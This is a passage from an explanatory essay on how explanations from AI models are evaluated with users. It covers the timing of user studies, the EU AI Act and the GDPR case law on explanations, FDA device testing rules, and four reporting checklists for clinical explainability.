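The defence holds for tests of faithfulness but not for tests with people. A short decision tree is its own explanation, so there is no separate account that could misrepresent it. Whether people can use the tree is another question, as the experiments with New York flats and with Tapestry's staff showed for other simple models. Supporters of interpretable models say that they keep them small enough for people to follow, and researchers can only confirm that by testing the models with people.

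### The case for waiting

Testing with users too early can also do harm. *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, a 2007 paper on software design by Greenberg and Buxton, argues that an early prototype has so many superficial faults that a user test may lead designers to abandon a good idea. Tests can also favour familiar designs, even though reluctant users may come to like a product once they get used to it. The paper also argues that a successful test of an academic prototype may exaggerate its worth, because the test doesn't show how people would use it in everyday practice.

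*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which participants who saw a new kind of explanation, a graph of image regions, took 140% more time to answer questions, while ordinary heatmaps added no time. Instead of dropping the graphs, the inventors added interactive arrows, after which response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. The example is a good reason not to reject a method after one early test, but it doesn't justify skipping that test, since the inventors presumably learned from it what to fix.

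Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a related objection, that useful methods often come before a proper understanding of them, as in deep learning. They reply that deep-learning researchers could measure their progress by falling error rates, while research on explanations has no comparable measure. Stumpf and colleagues would also delay user studies, but only until formal tests have shown that an explanation is technically sound.

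These reasons justify patience with new methods that lack expert tests, but they are a weak defence for LIME and SHAP, which are about ten years old and which practitioners already show to doctors.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in many regulated products such as medical devices. The credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the high-risk rules would probably not cover the fraud analysts' system.

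Three articles concern explanations, each for a different group. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output, and decide not to use the system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

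Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that year in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, because Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, doesn't list it among the postponed parts. But the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying them start in December 2027. A court may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before then.

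| Rule | Who should understand | Applies from | Requires a test of the explanation with those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person who oversees the system | The same dates | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 | No |
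| Data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | The person whose data the company used | Already in force | No |

Article 14 comes closest to requiring an expert test, because it concerns whether a user, such as a doctor, can interpret an output correctly and avoid relying on it too much. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues measured something very similar. But the Act lets providers choose how to show this. Article 9 requires them to test high-risk systems against measures they have fixed in advance, but it doesn't say that users must take part, so a provider might rely on formal scores and a well-written manual.

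Technical standards could still close this gap, because the law presumes that systems that follow them comply with it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. The others are still in preparation. If the standard for human oversight required tests with the intended users, it would probably lead to more expert testing than any position paper would.

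The EU Court of Justice has also ruled on what makes an explanation intelligible. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that she must receive a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data were used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

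The ruling thus calls for an explanation that faithfully describes what happened and that she can understand. It doesn't require evidence that people in her position would understand the explanation. The legal scholars consulted in *The explanation dialogues* could say whether an explanation seemed to comply with the law, but their responses can't show whether ordinary applicants would understand it. The court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which gives some reason for concern because such explanations hindered the human resources managers in *Explained, yet misunderstood*.

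### American rules for medical devices

American rules come closer to requiring expert tests, but the tests cover the whole device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2016 that manufacturers check whether the intended users can operate a device safely, with at least 15 people from each main user group. Such a test would include a heatmap if misreading it could cause serious harm. Separate FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images describes studies in which clinicians read images with and without the software.

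These tests do involve domain experts, but they compare the whole product with unaided reading, so they can't isolate the effect of an explanation. If the flags produced the entire gain, a manufacturer could still present the result as evidence for the product and keep a useless heatmap in it.

Explanations can help companies avoid FDA review for some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain programs that advise clinicians do not count as medical devices if they are meant to let the clinician independently review the basis for the advice. Programs that analyse medical images are not eligible. The law does not require evidence that clinicians actually review the basis or notice when it is wrong. In the experiment by Bergomi and colleagues, clinicians accepted most of the wrong predictions despite having explanations.

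### Four reporting tools

Researchers have tried to improve matters with checklists. DECIDE-AI (2022) is a guideline for reporting the first small trials of AI decision support with real patients, and isn't specific to explanations. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) has 14 items for explanations in clinical tools. Lago and colleagues at the FDA propose a scorecard for explanations in medical imaging, but it isn't official guidance. The 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues ends with a five-point checklist.

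| Tool | Expert participants | Group that sees the prediction alone | Error cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Yes, the clinicians who use the system | Not required | Yes, the system's significant errors and any harm to patients |
| Brankovic and colleagues | Partly, as raters of the explanations | Not required | The model's errors, but not how clinicians respond to them |
| Lago and colleagues | Implied for one of four criteria | Implied for the same criterion | Conditions in which the explanation method fails |
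| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The intended users, or a validated substitute | Not required | Not required |

A study could satisfy any of these tools, except perhaps the scorecard, without measuring the effect of adding an explanation. DECIDE-AI is the strongest of them on errors. It also asks researchers to report when and why clinicians departed from the AI's advice. Comparing those reports with the AI's mistakes would show any over-reliance.

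CLIX-M relies heavily on clinicians' opinions. Clinicians rate on four-point scales whether an explanation is relevant, coherent and actionable, though researchers may use the medical literature to judge relevance instead. No item measures whether clinicians' decisions improve. For "correctness", Brankovic and colleagues suggest comparing a heatmap with the region known to matter, but this tests plausibility. They also ask developers to compare the features behind right and wrong predictions, which could expose a fault such as the scanner tag.

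They also recommend showing users only variables that are highly relevant and actionable, with others at most as optional context. Their example is a patient's length of stay in hospital, which predicts deterioration but which a clinician can't act on. A scanner tag is neither relevant nor actionable, so a dashboard that followed this advice could leave out the one feature that would have let doctors notice that fault.

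The scorecard from Lago and colleagues covers consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Usefulness, the explanation's effect on how well people do a task, is the right outcome to measure. However, they want their framework to reduce the need for user studies, and they tested only the first three criteria. They ran a lesion detector on 150 synthetic breast X-rays and compared heatmaps from two methods. Rotating an image or lowering the simulated radiation dose changed the heatmaps noticeably, even though the detector's accuracy stayed the same. One method also located the lesions much better than the other. No radiologist took part, so the usefulness of both methods remains unknown.

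There is little evidence so far that researchers use the three tools designed for explanations. The tools date from 2025 or 2026, too late for most of the studies described in earlier sections. Brankovic and colleagues call theirs provisional and plan to revise it with a Delphi panel, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they approach agreement. Srinivas admits that the position paper's authors don't always meet their own five criteria, and says that a paper need not satisfy all of them. He treats only one as close to compulsory, that a paper's claims should be falsifiable, and an author can meet it without recruiting users.
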